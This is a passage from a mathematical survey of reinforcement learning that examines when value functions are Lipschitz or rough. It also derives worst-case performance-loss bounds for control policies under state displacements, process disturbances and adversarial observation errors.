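At $\gamma=0.8$, $\gamma L=0.96$ and the value function has a Lipschitz constant of $1/(1-0.96)=25$. A displacement of 0.0001 can then add at most 0.0025 to the cost, and it actually adds 0.0022. At $\gamma=0.9$ the Hölder exponent is 0.58. At $\gamma=0.99$ it is only 0.055, so halving the added cost requires making the displacement about 290,000 times smaller, an improvement no sensor or actuator offers. A value function with such a small exponent is discontinuous for practical purposes, though formally continuous.

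The bound in the third row of the earlier table is nearly exact here. For starting points between 0 and 1, the state never leaves that interval, so $D=1$. With a displacement of 0.0001 and $\gamma=0.99$, the bound is 63.7 and the true figure is 63.4.

The problem occurs only at $s=0$. From any other starting state, the system reaches a wall in finitely many steps and the value function has a finite slope, although that slope is already about 35,000 at $s=0.0001$. A robot balancing at an unstable point has the same problem if its policy never corrects. The policy $a=-0.7s$ from the previous section removes the problem.

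Optimal value functions can fail to be Lipschitz in the same way when no action can correct the displacement. *Lipschitz Regularity in Wasserstein Robust Stochastic Optimal Control*, by Shengbo Wang and Jose Blanchet, gives an example with a single action, so the only policy is optimal. The state doubles at each step until it reaches 1. For $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, the discount factor is $\gamma=2^{-\alpha}$ and the reward is $x^\alpha-\gamma\min(2x,1)^\alpha$, which is zero up to $x=1/2$ and Lipschitz on the whole interval. Substituting $V(x)=x^\alpha$ into the Bellman equation confirms that it is the value function. With $\alpha=1/2$ and $\gamma\approx0.71$, the value is $\sqrt{x}$, whose slope is unbounded near zero. The formula of Harder and Peitz gives the exponent $\ln(1/\gamma)/\ln2=\alpha$, which matches the exponent of $V$ exactly.

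### Growth rates along a trajectory

The constant $L$ is the worst growth in any single step from any state. A trajectory may meet that worst case rarely or never. The maximal Lyapunov exponent $\lambda$ instead measures the long-run average rate at which trajectories separate from one particular trajectory, after an infinitesimal displacement in the worst direction:

$$\lambda=\limsup_{t\to\infty}\ \limsup_{d\to0}\ \frac1t\ln\frac{d_t}{d},$$

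where $d_t$ is the separation after $t$ steps. A positive $\lambda$ means exponential separation, and a negative one means convergence. In the position and velocity example of the previous section, the closed-loop constant was 2.12, yet every displacement eventually halved at each step, so $\lambda=\ln0.5\approx-0.69$. The exponent also depends on the starting state. In the system with walls it is $\ln1.2\approx0.18$ at zero, but from any other point nearby trajectories end up at the same wall and stop differing at all.

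Wang and colleagues restate the race in these terms. They take a deterministic policy and a bounded state space, with dynamics, cost and policy that are all locally Lipschitz. They also assume that trajectories starting $d$ apart are never more than $K_1de^{\lambda t}$ apart, which turns the limit in the definition into a bound for every step. If $\lambda>-\ln\gamma$, the value function is Hölder continuous at the starting state with exponent

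$$\beta=\frac{-\ln\gamma}{\lambda}.$$

This is Harder and Peitz's exponent with $e^\lambda$ in place of $L$, and the proof again splits the sum where the separation saturates. At $\gamma=0.99$ the threshold is $\lambda\approx0.01$, where the separation doubles every 69 steps. A positive $\lambda$ alone is therefore not enough to lose the Lipschitz guarantee. In their later paper on value estimation, Wang and colleagues describe $\lambda$ as typically positive in continuous-control tasks, but it could still be below the threshold. A later section reports values of $\lambda$ measured on trained agents.

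Below the threshold the value function is Lipschitz at the starting state, and the geometric sum supplies the constant. If $K_2$ is the Lipschitz constant of the cost under the policy, then

$$|V^\pi(s')-V^\pi(s)|\le K_1K_2\,d\sum_{t\ge0}(\gamma e^{\lambda})^t=\frac{K_1K_2}{1-\gamma e^{\lambda}}\,d .$$

The 2023 paper mistakenly ends this calculation with the denominator $1-(\lambda+\ln\gamma)$. Below the threshold, $\lambda+\ln\gamma$ is negative, so the fraction is less than 1, but the first term of the sum alone is 1. For the system with walls and $\gamma=0.8$, the fraction gives 0.96, while the correct sum is 25. The error does not affect the conclusion that the value function is Lipschitz.

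The value function can be Lipschitz even above the threshold, and overlooking this is a more serious misreading. The paper titles its theorem "Non-smoothness", but the theorem only limits how much the value can vary and does not prove that it varies that much. As the paper notes, a constant cost gives a constant value function whatever the dynamics. For a less trivial example, let the state be a point $x$ on a circle of circumference 1, let each step double it (so $\lambda=\ln2$), and let the reward be $\cos(2\pi x)-0.9\cos(4\pi x)$. At $\gamma=0.9$ the second term cancels the discounted first term of the next step, so the value function is $\cos(2\pi x)$. Its Lipschitz constant is about 6.3, although $\lambda$ is more than six times the threshold.

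The example with walls shows that Lipschitz continuity actually fails. In that example, Wang and colleagues bound the added cost from below by $\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}d^{\,\beta}$ with the same $\beta$, so no larger exponent is possible at zero.

### Value functions that are rough everywhere

The walls produce one bad point, but chaotic dynamics can produce a value function that has no slope anywhere. Harder and Peitz cite a 1983 result of Yamaguti and Hata on the logistic map, $x'=4x(1-x)$ on $[0,1]$. With reward $r(x)=x$ and any $\gamma\ge1/2$, the value function is continuous but nowhere differentiable.

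A change of variable explains the result. Write $x=(1-\cos\theta)/2$. Then $4x(1-x)=(1-\cos2\theta)/2$, so each step of the logistic map doubles the angle $\theta$, and the discounted sum becomes

$$V(x)=\frac{1}{2(1-\gamma)}-\frac12\sum_{n\ge0}\gamma^n\cos(2^n\theta).$$

The last sum is Weierstrass's function, the classical example of a continuous function without a derivative. Each term has $\gamma$ times the amplitude of the previous one but oscillates twice as fast, so its maximum slope is $2\gamma$ times as large. These maximum slopes have a finite sum exactly when $\gamma<1/2$.

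The map also illustrates the gap between $L$ and $\lambda$. Its worst one-step growth is $L=4$, at the two ends of the interval, while trajectories from a typical point separate by a factor of 2 per step on average. The threshold at $\gamma=1/2$ therefore corresponds to $\lambda=\ln2$, but $L$ still matters at the ends. Trajectories separate from the fixed point at 0 by a factor of 4 per step, and the value function is infinitely steep there for every $\gamma\ge1/4$. At $\gamma=0.8$ the Hölder exponent is about 0.16 at the ends and 0.32 at typical interior points.

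Mathematicians measure this kind of roughness by the Hausdorff dimension of the graph, which is 1 for a smooth curve and approaches 2 for a curve jagged enough to nearly fill an area. Shen's *Hausdorff dimension of the graphs of the classical Weierstrass functions* (2015) proves that for the doubling map the dimension is $2+\ln\gamma/\ln2$ whenever $\gamma>1/2$. This gives 1.68 at $\gamma=0.8$ and 1.99 at $\gamma=0.99$.

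Rough value functions are the norm for systems like the circle example, and the reward that produced a smooth one is an exception. Take the map $x\mapsto bx$ on the circle, for a whole number $b\ge2$, and a discount factor $\gamma$ above $1/b$. Ren and Shen showed in *A Dichotomy for the Weierstrass-type functions* (2020) that if the reward is real analytic, meaning it is given locally by a power series, then either the value function is also real analytic or its graph has dimension $2+\log_b\gamma$. *Dimensions of surface repellers and attractors of non-linear planar IFSs* (2026) extends the result to much less smooth rewards and shows that, for any non-constant reward, the smooth outcome occurs at only finitely many discount factors above $1/b$. In the circle example, changing $\gamma$ from 0.9 to 0.95 while keeping the same reward makes the cancellation incomplete and leaves a small Weierstrass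 function whose leading term has amplitude 0.05. The theorems cover only these very regular expanding maps, so they are only suggestive for a simulated robot.

The roughness of the value function depends on the policy as much as on the environment. Harder and Peitz obtain the logistic map from a controlled system $x'=4ax(1-x)$ by always choosing $a=1$. If the policy always chooses $a=0.5$ instead, every state strictly between 0 and 1 converges to 0.5, and the value function is smooth on that interval.

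### Estimates for simulated robots

Wang and colleagues looked for the same roughness in standard control tasks, but varied the policy parameters $\theta$ instead of the starting state. They prove that the return as a function of $\theta$ has a Hölder exponent at least as large as the value function's, $-\ln\gamma/\lambda$. To estimate the exponent, they drew many parameter vectors from a Gaussian distribution centered on a randomly chosen, untrained policy and computed the variance of the return. For a Lipschitz function, this variance shrinks at least as fast as the square of the distribution's width, so a log-log plot of variance against width has a slope of about 2 or more. A slope below 2 indicates an exponent below 1.

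For an inverted pendulum, the slope was 1.980, which is consistent with a Lipschitz return. For the acrobot, a two-link pendulum with a motor only at the middle joint, the estimated exponent was 0.43. For the one-legged hopper, the slope was also far below 2. All these estimates use $\gamma=0.9$, and the plotted curves for the acrobot and the hopper were even rougher at $\gamma=0.99$.

These figures are evidence about training, where a small change in the weights can alter the return abruptly. They are only indirect evidence about displaced states, because the same separation of trajectories drives both effects but the experiments never moved the starting state. The experiments also truncated the infinite return to its first 1,000 terms. Such a finite sum is differentiable when the dynamics are, so the exponent of 0.43 describes the landscape at the sampled scales, not in the mathematical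 limit.

### Rewards that jump

In the cases so far, the reward was Lipschitz and the dynamics made the value function non-Lipschitz. Many tasks give a reward for reaching a goal, and that reward jumps at the edge of the goal. *Coarse-Grained Smoothness for RL in Metric Spaces* (Gottesman, Asadi and colleagues, 2021) shows that the optimal action value is then usually discontinuous, even if the dynamics are well behaved. In the paper's example, a swimmer on a line moves against a current and receives a reward on reaching the far end. If the swimmer gains 0.1 per step, the number of steps still needed changes by one every 0.1 along the line, and the value changes by a factor of $\gamma$ at each of these points. Trajectories in this system never move apart, so $L=1$ until they reach the goal.

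These jumps are frequent but small. With a goal reward of 1 and $\gamma=0.99$, each changes the value by at most 0.01. Gottesman and colleagues therefore propose computing the Lipschitz constant only over pairs of states at least some minimum distance apart. With a minimum distance of 0.1, the swimmer's value function has a coarse constant of at most 0.2, while its ordinary constant is infinite. The coarse constant is more useful for pushes of 0.1 or more. It does not help with the unstable balance point, where the constant is still about 8,200 at $\gamma=0.99$ even with a minimum distance of 0.01.

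Adding Gaussian noise to the swimmer's actions, with a standard deviation of 3 per cent of the largest action, removed the jumps, but the steepest slopes were still far greater than the coarse slope.

### Smoothing by noise

Noise restores regularity in the chaotic case too, and Harder and Peitz derive the resulting slope. Let $\Phi$ be the closed-loop map, and before each step add a fresh Gaussian error $\xi$ with standard deviation $\sigma$ in every coordinate. The new value function $w$ satisfies

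$$w(x)=r(x)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[w(\Phi(x+\xi))\big]=r(x)+\gamma\int w(\Phi(y))\,p(y-x)\,dy,$$

where $p$ is the Gaussian density. In the integral, $x$ appears only inside $p$. The derivative therefore falls on the smooth density and never touches $w$ or $\Phi$, which may be as rough as they like. The gradient of $p(y-x)$ with respect to $x$ is $p(y-x)(y-x)/\sigma^2$, and so

$$\nabla w(x)=\nabla r(x)+\frac{\gamma}{\sigma^2}\,\mathbb{E}\big[w(\Phi(x+\xi))\,\xi\big].$$

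The formula contains $1/\sigma^2$, but the slope grows only like $1/\sigma$, because $\xi$ itself is of size $\sigma$. If rewards lie between 0 and $R$, then $w$ lies between 0 and $R/(1-\gamma)$. Subtracting the midpoint of this range from $w$ changes nothing, since $\xi$ averages to zero. The average size of $\xi$ in any one direction is about $0.8\sigma$, and therefore

$$L_w\le L_r+\frac{0.4\,\gamma R}{(1-\gamma)\,\sigma}.$$

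For the logistic map with $\gamma=0.8$ and $\sigma=0.01$, which Harder and Peitz plot, the bound is about 160. Halving the noise roughly doubles it.

This is the total variation bound of the previous section in another form, and the Wasserstein distance would have missed the effect. Two Gaussian clouds whose centres are a centimetre apart have a Wasserstein distance of one centimetre however wide they are, but widening them increases their overlap, which makes the expected values similar. In *On Distributional Reinforcement Learning in Chaotic Dynamical Systems*, Rudd-Jones, Musolesi and Pérez-Ortiz (2026) prove that the distribution of returns varies with the state at a rate of at most $L_r/(1-\gamma L_P)$ if the transitions satisfy $\gamma L_P<1$ in Wasserstein distance. They argue that noise in practical problems makes this condition realistic even in chaotic systems, and acknowledge that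 the result brings no gain in a deterministic system. But noise of a fixed size does not by itself lower $L_P$ either, because it widens the distributions without bringing their centres closer. In the system with walls, the constant for states near zero is still 1.2 with noise of 0.01.

That system also shows that a value function can be smooth even when the outcome is bad from every state. With $\sigma=0.01$ and $\gamma=0.99$, the value function has a Lipschitz constant of at most about 3,950, so a displacement of 0.0001 changes the expected cost by at most 0.4, compared with 63 without noise. The change is smaller only because the balance point has become worse. Noise immediately moves the state away from zero, so the expected cost of starting there rises from 0 to about 80, almost the same as from neighbouring states.

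Random actions have a related effect during training. *Mollification Effects of Policy Gradient Methods* (Wang, Herbert and Gao, 2024) studies policies that add Gaussian noise to a mean action. The expected action value then satisfies the heat equation, with the mean as position and the variance as time, so a larger variance smooths out rapid oscillations. It also moves the objective away from the original problem. If only a narrow range of actions is good, strong noise averages away their high value. In a task where the hopper must stand, training failed both with very small variance, which left the landscape rough, and with very large variance, which erased the solution. The smoothing disappears when the noise is removed, so a policy trained with random actions but run deterministically has the value function of the deterministic system.

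### Smoothing by robustness to model error

Regularity can also return without any random noise, through a change in what the value function measures. In the main setting of *Lipschitz Regularity in Wasserstein Robust Stochastic Optimal Control*, an adversary may replace the predicted next-state distribution at every step with any other within Wasserstein distance $\delta$. The robust optimal value is the largest return that a policy can secure against the worst such choices. Wang and Blanchet prove that this function is locally Lipschitz for every positive $\delta$, however large $L_P$ is. With rewards between 0 and $R$ and the Wasserstein distance defined earlier, their argument gives

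$$L_V\le L_r+\frac{L_P}{\delta}\cdot\frac{R}{1-\gamma},$$

where $L_r$ and $L_P$ measure changes in the state for a fixed action.

Moving the state by $d$ moves the predicted next-state distribution by at most $L_Pd$, so any distribution the adversary can choose from one state is also available from the other if the radius grows from $\delta$ to $\delta+L_Pd$. The worst-case value is a convex, decreasing function of the radius that starts at no more than $H=R/(1-\gamma)$ and never falls below zero. At radius $\delta$ it cannot be falling faster than $H/\delta$, because by convexity it would have fallen at least that fast at every smaller radius and dropped by more than $H$ in total. Multiplying $H/\delta$ by the extra radius $L_Pd$ gives the second term of the bound. As in the total variation bound, the result does not depend on how steep the value function is at the next state.

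The theorem requires some mild conditions. Rewards must be continuous, non-negative and Lipschitz in the state, and for each action the predicted next-state distribution must be Lipschitz in the state with some finite constant. Closed and bounded sets of states must be compact, as they are in Euclidean space. If rewards are unbounded, the theorem also needs a weight function $\kappa\ge1$ that limits their growth. The expected reward may be at most a fixed multiple of $\kappa$, and the expected weight of the next state may be at most $D_\kappa$ times the current weight, with $\gamma D_\kappa<1$. The Lipschitz constant can then grow with $\kappa$, so the general result is only local. For bounded rewards, $\kappa=1$ works.

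In a second version, the adversary alters the distribution of the random disturbance that drives the system instead of altering the next state directly. This version needs a stronger condition, which is that a change of proportional size in the disturbance can reproduce any effect a displacement has on the next state. The condition holds when the disturbance adds directly to every coordinate of the state, but it generally fails when no disturbance reaches some coordinate. Wang and Blanchet require only approximate reproduction, provided the remaining mismatch grows by a factor of less than $1/\gamma$ per step.

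In the doubling example, an adversary that perturbs the state removes the value function's infinite slope at 0. With $\gamma\approx0.71$, the ordinary value is $\sqrt{x}$. If the adversary can move the next state by $\delta=0.1$, it can send any $x$ up to 0.05 to 0, where the reward stays zero. The robust value is therefore zero for all $x$ up to 0.05, and its Lipschitz constant is at most about 21. As with noise, the function becomes flatter because the estimate for the better states falls.

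The theorem therefore provides little information about the loss when somebody pushes a robot once and its dynamics otherwise follow the model. That loss depends on the ordinary value function $V^\pi$, which may remain infinitely steep even when the robust value function is smooth. The theorem is useful for computing and learning robust policies, because errors from a coarse grid of states or an approximate model remain limited.

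It also depends on how the adversary's changes are measured. Many robust methods use the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is infinite if the altered distribution gives positive probability to an outcome that has zero probability under the original, so the adversary can change nothing in a deterministic system. In the doubling example, the robust value is therefore still $x^\alpha$, with the same infinite slope at zero.

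## Bounds on performance loss under state perturbations

The Lipschitz constant of $V^\pi$ directly bounds the loss from a single push. Repeated pushes and faulty sensors require more work, because the errors recur while the policy keeps reacting to them. For a fixed policy $\pi$ and errors of size at most $\varepsilon$, the bounds are:

| Perturbation | Largest loss of expected return |
|---|---|
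| One state displacement | $L_V\,\varepsilon$ |
| Process disturbance at every step | $\dfrac{\gamma L_V\,\varepsilon}{1-\gamma}$ |
| Observation perturbation at every step, deterministic policy | $\dfrac{L_{Q,a}L_\pi\,\varepsilon}{1-\gamma}$ |

Here $L_{Q,a}$ is the Lipschitz constant of $Q^\pi$ with respect to the action, with the state held fixed.

The displacement bound is simply the definition of $L_V$.

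For a process disturbance, let $\bar s_{t+1}$ be the next state that the dynamics would have produced without the latest disturbance, and let $s_{t+1}$ be the state that the disturbance puts in its place. The Bellman equation splits the total loss into one term per disturbance:

$$V^\pi(s_0)-\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t\ge0}\gamma^t r_t\Big]=\sum_{t\ge0}\gamma^{t+1}\,\mathbb{E}\big[V^\pi(\bar s_{t+1})-V^\pi(s_{t+1})\big].$$

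Each term is the loss from a single displacement, so it is at most $L_V\varepsilon$ before discounting. The weights $\gamma, \gamma^2, \dots$ sum to $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$. Each disturbance may depend on everything that has happened so far, so the proof covers an opponent who watches the robot before choosing each push. If $V^\pi$ is only Hölder continuous, with constant $C$ and exponent $\beta$, $C\varepsilon^\beta$ replaces $L_V\varepsilon$.

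### The performance difference lemma

A faulty sensor leaves the state alone and changes the action, so the comparison is between two ways of acting in the same environment. The standard tool for this is the performance difference lemma, which Kakade and Langford published in 2002. It uses the advantage $A^\pi(s,a)=Q^\pi(s,a)-V^\pi(s)$, which measures how much the agent gains by taking action $a$ once instead of letting $\pi$ choose. For any two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$,

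$$V^{\pi'}(s_0)-V^{\pi}(s_0)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi'}\Big[\sum_{t\ge0}\gamma^t A^\pi(s_t,a_t)\Big].$$

The return of $\pi'$ minus the return of $\pi$ equals the expected discounted sum of the advantages, under $\pi$, of the actions $\pi'$ takes along its own trajectories. If every action of $\pi'$ has an advantage of $-0.2$, its return is lower than that of $\pi$ by $0.2/(1-\gamma)$, or 20 at $\gamma=0.99$.

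The proof uses the fact that $A^\pi(s_t,a_t)$ is the expected value of $r_t+\gamma V^\pi(s_{t+1})-V^\pi(s_t)$. In the discounted sum, the value of every state after $s_0$ appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, with the same weight, so these terms cancel. This leaves the discounted sum of rewards, whose expectation is $V^{\pi'}(s_0)$, minus $V^\pi(s_0)$. The cancellation requires $\gamma^TV^\pi(s_T)$ to vanish as $T$ grows, which bounded rewards guarantee.

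Now let $\pi'$ be the same deterministic policy with faulty observations, so that it takes the action $\pi(\hat s_t)$ for some reading $\hat s_t$ within $\varepsilon$ of the true state $s_t$. The lemma gives

$$\text{loss}=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t\ge0}\gamma^t\big(Q^\pi(s_t,\pi(s_t))-Q^\pi(s_t,\pi(\hat s_t))\big)\Big].$$

The two actions in each term differ by at most $L_\pi\varepsilon$, so their values differ by at most $L_{Q,a}L_\pi\varepsilon$. Summing the discounted terms gives the bound in the table. This sum accounts for the effect of wrong actions on later states, because the action value includes the later consequences of one wrong action and every later misreading has its own term.

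$L_{Q,a}$ depends in turn on the value function. The proof by Dann and colleagues includes the bound

$$L_{Q,a}\le L_r^a+\gamma L_P^aL_V .$$

A steep value function can increase the performance loss from sensor errors, but only if the policy reacts to the sensor and the action affects the next state.

The same argument works for stochastic policies if $L_\pi$ is defined using the Wasserstein distance between action distributions. *Delayed Reinforcement Learning by Imitation* (2022) proves the necessary step by applying the Wasserstein inequality for averages to the action value. *Tight Performance Guarantees of Imitator Policies with Continuous Actions* (2022) combines this step with the lemma to bound how much worse an imitator performs than the expert it copies. A policy acting on perturbed states can be treated as the imitator, with the same policy acting on the true states as the expert.

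### Exact losses in a simple system

In the running example, the next state is $s'=1.2s+a$, the reward is $-|s|$, the policy is $a=-0.7s$ and $\gamma=0.9$, which gives $L_V\approx1.82$. Suppose the system starts at zero and $\varepsilon=0.01$.

The bound for process disturbances is $0.9\times1.82\times0.01/0.1\approx0.164$. A push of $+0.01$ at every step moves the state to 0.01, 0.015, 0.0175 and so on towards 0.02, and the resulting discounted cost equals this bound.

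The reward does not depend on the action, and one unit of action moves the next state by one unit, so $L_{Q,a}=0.9\times1.82\approx1.64$. The bound for sensor errors is therefore $1.64\times0.7\times0.01/0.1\approx0.115$. A sensor that always reads 0.01 too low adds 0.007 to every action, which is equivalent to a push of 0.007 at every step. The resulting loss is 0.7 times the previous one and again equals the bound.

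Other policies for the same system give the following worst-case losses, all of them exact:

| Policy | One displacement | Disturbance at every step | Misreading at every step |
|---|---|---|---|
| $a=0$ | unbounded | unbounded | 0 |
| $a=-0.2s$ | 0.100 | 0.900 | 0.180 |
| $a=-0.7s$ | 0.018 | 0.164 | 0.115 |
| $a=-1.2s$ | 0.010 | 0.090 | 0.108 |
| $a=-2s$ | 0.036 | 0.321 | 0.643 |

Sensor errors do not affect the policy $a=0$, but it does nothing to correct for pushes. Among policies that respond to the state, steeper ones lose less to sensor errors until the slope reaches 1.2. The same sensor error causes an action error six times as large under $a=-1.2s$ as under $a=-0.2s$, but the value function is a tenth as steep, so an action error of the same size causes a tenth of the loss. Reducing $L_\pi$ alone can therefore increase even the loss from sensor errors, which it is supposed to limit.

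These worst cases occur only when the errors reinforce each other. If each push in the running example is $+0.01$ or $-0.01$ with equal probability, the pushes partly cancel and the expected cost falls from 0.164 to 0.09. For sensor errors with random signs, it falls from 0.115 to 0.063. A constant sensor offset can therefore increase the cost more than noise of the same size.

### Flat values with a steep policy, and the reverse

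In the running example, the steepness of the value function and the steepness of the policy both affect the loss from misreading the state. Two simpler systems separate these two effects completely.

Suppose the state $s$ never changes and the reward is $-|a-ks|$ for some large number $k$, as for a machine that must match its output to a fixed setting. The policy $a=ks$ always earns zero, so $V^\pi$ is zero everywhere and $L_V=0$. Displacing the state loses no reward, because the policy adapts at once. But if the sensor is wrong by $\varepsilon$, the action is wrong by $k\varepsilon$ at every step, and the total discounted loss is $k\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$. With $k=100$, $\varepsilon=0.01$ and $\gamma=0.9$, the loss is 10, even though the value function is flat. The observation bound gives the same number, since $L_{Q,a}=1$ and $L_\pi=k$.

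*Fitted Q-Iteration with Continuous Actions and Adaptive Data* (2026) describes a system that illustrates the reverse case. It has the doubling dynamics of the previous section, a reward equal to the state, and actions that have no effect. Sensor errors do not reduce the return of a constant policy, but the policy's value function is infinitely steep at zero for every $\gamma\ge1/2$. At $\gamma=0.9$, a state of about 0.001 has a value of 3.9 and the state 0 has a value of 0, so displacing the state by about 0.001 can reduce the return by 3.9 out of a possible 10.

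A measurement of $L_V$ alone therefore cannot certify a policy against sensor errors, and a measurement of $L_\pi$ alone cannot certify it against pushes.

### Stochastic policies and total variation distance

The observation bound requires action values to change gradually with the action. Total variation distance is more convenient when actions are discrete, such as button presses on a game controller, or when a small change in action can cause a crash.

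Zhang and colleagues proved the best-known bound of this kind for their SA-MDP, the decision process in which an adversary may replace the true state $s$ with any observation $\hat s$ from a permitted set $B(s)$. They first show that, for a fixed policy, finding the worst adversary is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem. The adversary's actions are the false observations, and its reward is the agent's reward with the sign reversed. The policy's value $\tilde V^\pi$ under this adversary satisfies

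$$\tilde V^\pi(s)=\min_{\hat s\in B(s)}\ \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi(\cdot\mid\hat s)}\Big[r(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}\big[\tilde V^\pi(s')\big]\Big],$$

and in a small problem, applying this equation repeatedly gives the exact loss. For larger problems they prove that

$$\max_s\big\{V^\pi(s)-\tilde V^\pi(s)\big\}\le C\,\max_s\max_{\hat s\in B(s)}\mathrm{TV}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid s),\pi(\cdot\mid\hat s)\big),$$

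where TV is the total variation distance. With $R_{\max}$ for the largest absolute reward, their constant is

$$C=2\Big[1+\frac{\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\Big]R_{\max}.$$

This constant is slightly too small. Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026), in *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning*, traced the error to a missing factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$ in one term of the proof and corrected the constant to

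$$C=\frac{2R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

The corrected constant follows directly from the performance difference lemma. Action values lie between $-R_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$ and $R_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$, so their averages under two action distributions differ by at most $2R_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$ times the total variation distance. Summing the discounted losses over all steps contributes the other factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$.

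A two-state example shows that the original constant can be too small. In the good state, action A earns 1 and keeps the agent there, while action B earns $-1$ and leads to a state that earns $-1$ forever. The policy always chooses A when its observation of the good state is correct, but chooses B with probability 0.1 when the observation is perturbed. At $\gamma=0.5$, perturbing every observation of the good state reduces its value from 2 to 1.27. The loss of 0.73 exceeds the original bound of 0.6 but not the corrected bound of 0.8. At $\gamma=0.99$, the two constants are 19,802 and 20,000 times $R_{\max}$, so the correction rarely matters in practice.

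Bukharin, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Adversarial Regularization*, prove a similar bound directly in terms of a policy's Lipschitz constant. They assume rewards between $-1$ and 1 and measure changes in the policy by the $L_1$ distance, the sum of the absolute changes in the action probabilities, which is twice the total variation distance. If $L_\pi$ is the policy's constant under this distance and every observation error is at most $\varepsilon$, then

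$$\big|V^\pi(s)-V^{\tilde\pi}(s)\big|\le\frac{2L_\pi\varepsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2},$$

where $\tilde\pi$ is the policy with perturbed observations. The errors may differ from step to step.

The proof compares the agent's state distributions with and without perturbations. Misreading the state once changes the distribution of the next state by at most $L_\pi\varepsilon$, so after $t$ steps the two distributions differ by at most $tL_\pi\varepsilon$. Discounting and adding these differences gives $\gamma L_\pi\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)^2$, and the direct effect of the altered actions on the reward adds $L_\pi\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$. The sum is $L_\pi\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)^2$, so the factor of 2 in the theorem is unnecessary, and without it the result agrees with the corrected SA-MDP bound.

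Neither bound requires the environment to be smooth, because both allow for the worst possible consequence of every changed action. They therefore hold on the loading dock, where the value drops abruptly at the edge.

Bukharin and colleagues show that in a smooth environment, a smooth policy can be nearly optimal. Suppose the rewards have Lipschitz constant $L_r$ and the transitions have Lipschitz constant $L_P$ in the $L_1$ distance, and let $L_Q=L_r+\gamma L_P/(1-\gamma)$. For a finite set of $|\mathcal A|$ actions and any $\delta>0$, some policy comes within $2\delta/(1-\gamma)$ of the optimal value in every state and has an $L_1$ Lipschitz constant of at most $|\mathcal A|\ln|\mathcal A|\,L_Q/\delta$. The policy chooses each action with probability proportional to $\exp\big(Q^*(s,a)\ln|\mathcal A|/\delta\big)$, so it shifts gradually between two actions where an optimal policy would switch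 abruptly. The printed proof contains a slip, because its choice of exponent bounds the total probability of poor actions by 1 instead of $\delta$. The theorem still holds, because the average of $Q^*$ under this policy is within $\delta$ of the maximum.

Together, the two theorems give a weaker guarantee than either seems to give alone. With two actions, $L_Q=10$, $\gamma=0.9$ and $\delta=0.1$, the smooth policy loses at most 2 units of return out of a possible range of 20, but its Lipschitz constant can be as large as 139. The bound on the loss from observation errors of only 0.001 is then 13.9, even without the unnecessary factor of 2.

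### When no policy is best in every state

An ordinary MDP with finitely many states and actions always has a deterministic policy that is optimal from every state at once. Zhang and colleagues show with their three-state example that an SA-MDP may not. In each state the agent can stay or move on to the next state in a cycle. It earns 1 for leaving state 1 and for staying in state 2 or state 3, and nothing otherwise. The adversary can report any state as any other. With $\gamma=0.99$, an agent with correct observations can earn 100 from every state, but under the worst adversary the values are:

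| Policy | From state 1 | From state 2 | From state 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best policy for correct observations | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always stay | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Always move | 33.7 | 33.0 | 33.3 |
| Toss a fair coin | 50 | 50 | 50 |

A deterministic policy that stays for some reported states and moves for others gets no reward, because the adversary can always report a state that triggers the wrong action. The only other deterministic policies are "always stay" and "always move", and neither does as well as the coin toss from all three states. Randomizing can therefore strictly help against false observations, which it never does in an ordinary MDP.

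Allowing random choices still does not produce an optimal policy. An optimal policy would have to earn 100 from states 2 and 3, as "always stay" does, so it would have to stay with certainty whatever it observes. It would then earn nothing from state 1, where the coin toss earns 50. Zhang and colleagues suggest looking for a different definition of optimality or policies that remember earlier observations. Andam and colleagues instead compare policies by their average return over a given distribution of starting states. By that measure, with finitely many states and actions, there is a best policy among those that depend only on the current observation.

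The difficulty comes from the observations. *Robust Adversarial Policy Optimization Under Dynamics Uncertainty* (2026) proves that an optimal deterministic policy exists when the adversary alters the transitions but the agent sees the true state. The agent can then choose the best action for each state separately. In an SA-MDP, the same observation may come from several true states that need different actions, so a choice that is better for one state can be worse for another.

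*Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Q-learning with Bellman Infinity-error* (2024) rules out that conflict by assuming that the true state and every permitted observation of it have the same optimal action. The ordinary optimal policy is then also optimal under attack, since no permitted false observation changes its action. The paper argues that states violating the assumption are rare in real environments. Their rarity may not ensure safety, however, because an agent can pass through such a state on every run, for example when a robot must choose which side of a pillar to take.

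### Greedy policies and the action gap

A greedy policy takes the action with the highest action value. It is discontinuous where that action changes, so $L_\pi$ is infinite and the observation bound is vacuous. Rachelson and Lagoudakis provide a different guarantee, based on the action gap $\Delta(s)$, the difference in value between the best and second-best actions in state $s$.

Suppose that for each fixed action, $Q$ changes with the state at a rate of at most $L_Q$. At a distance $\rho$ from $s$, the value of the best action has fallen by at most $L_Q\rho$, and the value of any other action has risen by at most $L_Q\rho$. The gap has therefore shrunk by at most $2L_Q\rho$, and the greedy action stays the same within the radius

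$$\rho(s)=\frac{\Delta(s)}{2L_Q}.$$

If $L_Q=10$ per metre and the best action's value exceeds the second-best's by 0.5, the radius is 2.5 centimetres. A sensor error smaller than this leaves the action unchanged and causes no performance loss. With an action gap of 0.02, the radius is 1 millimetre. If an adversary can shift observations by at most $\varepsilon$, the shared-action assumption of the 2024 paper holds in every state whose optimal action gap exceeds $2L_Q\varepsilon$.

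The radius can be much smaller than necessary, because it allows for the worst case, in which the value of the best action falls while that of the next-best action rises. Often the values of all actions rise or fall together. If moving a metre towards a goal adds 10 to the value of every action, $L_Q$ is 10 but the gap between the values does not change, and the true radius is unlimited. A Lipschitz constant for the difference between two action values would give a larger radius in such cases.

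The radius shrinks to zero near a switching point, but for an optimal policy a misreading there costs little. Let $a$ be the best action at the true state $s$ and $\hat a$ the best action at the observed state $\hat s$, at most $\varepsilon$ away. Then

$$Q^*(s,\hat a)\ge Q^*(\hat s,\hat a)-L_Q\varepsilon\ge Q^*(\hat s,a)-L_Q\varepsilon\ge Q^*(s,a)-2L_Q\varepsilon .$$

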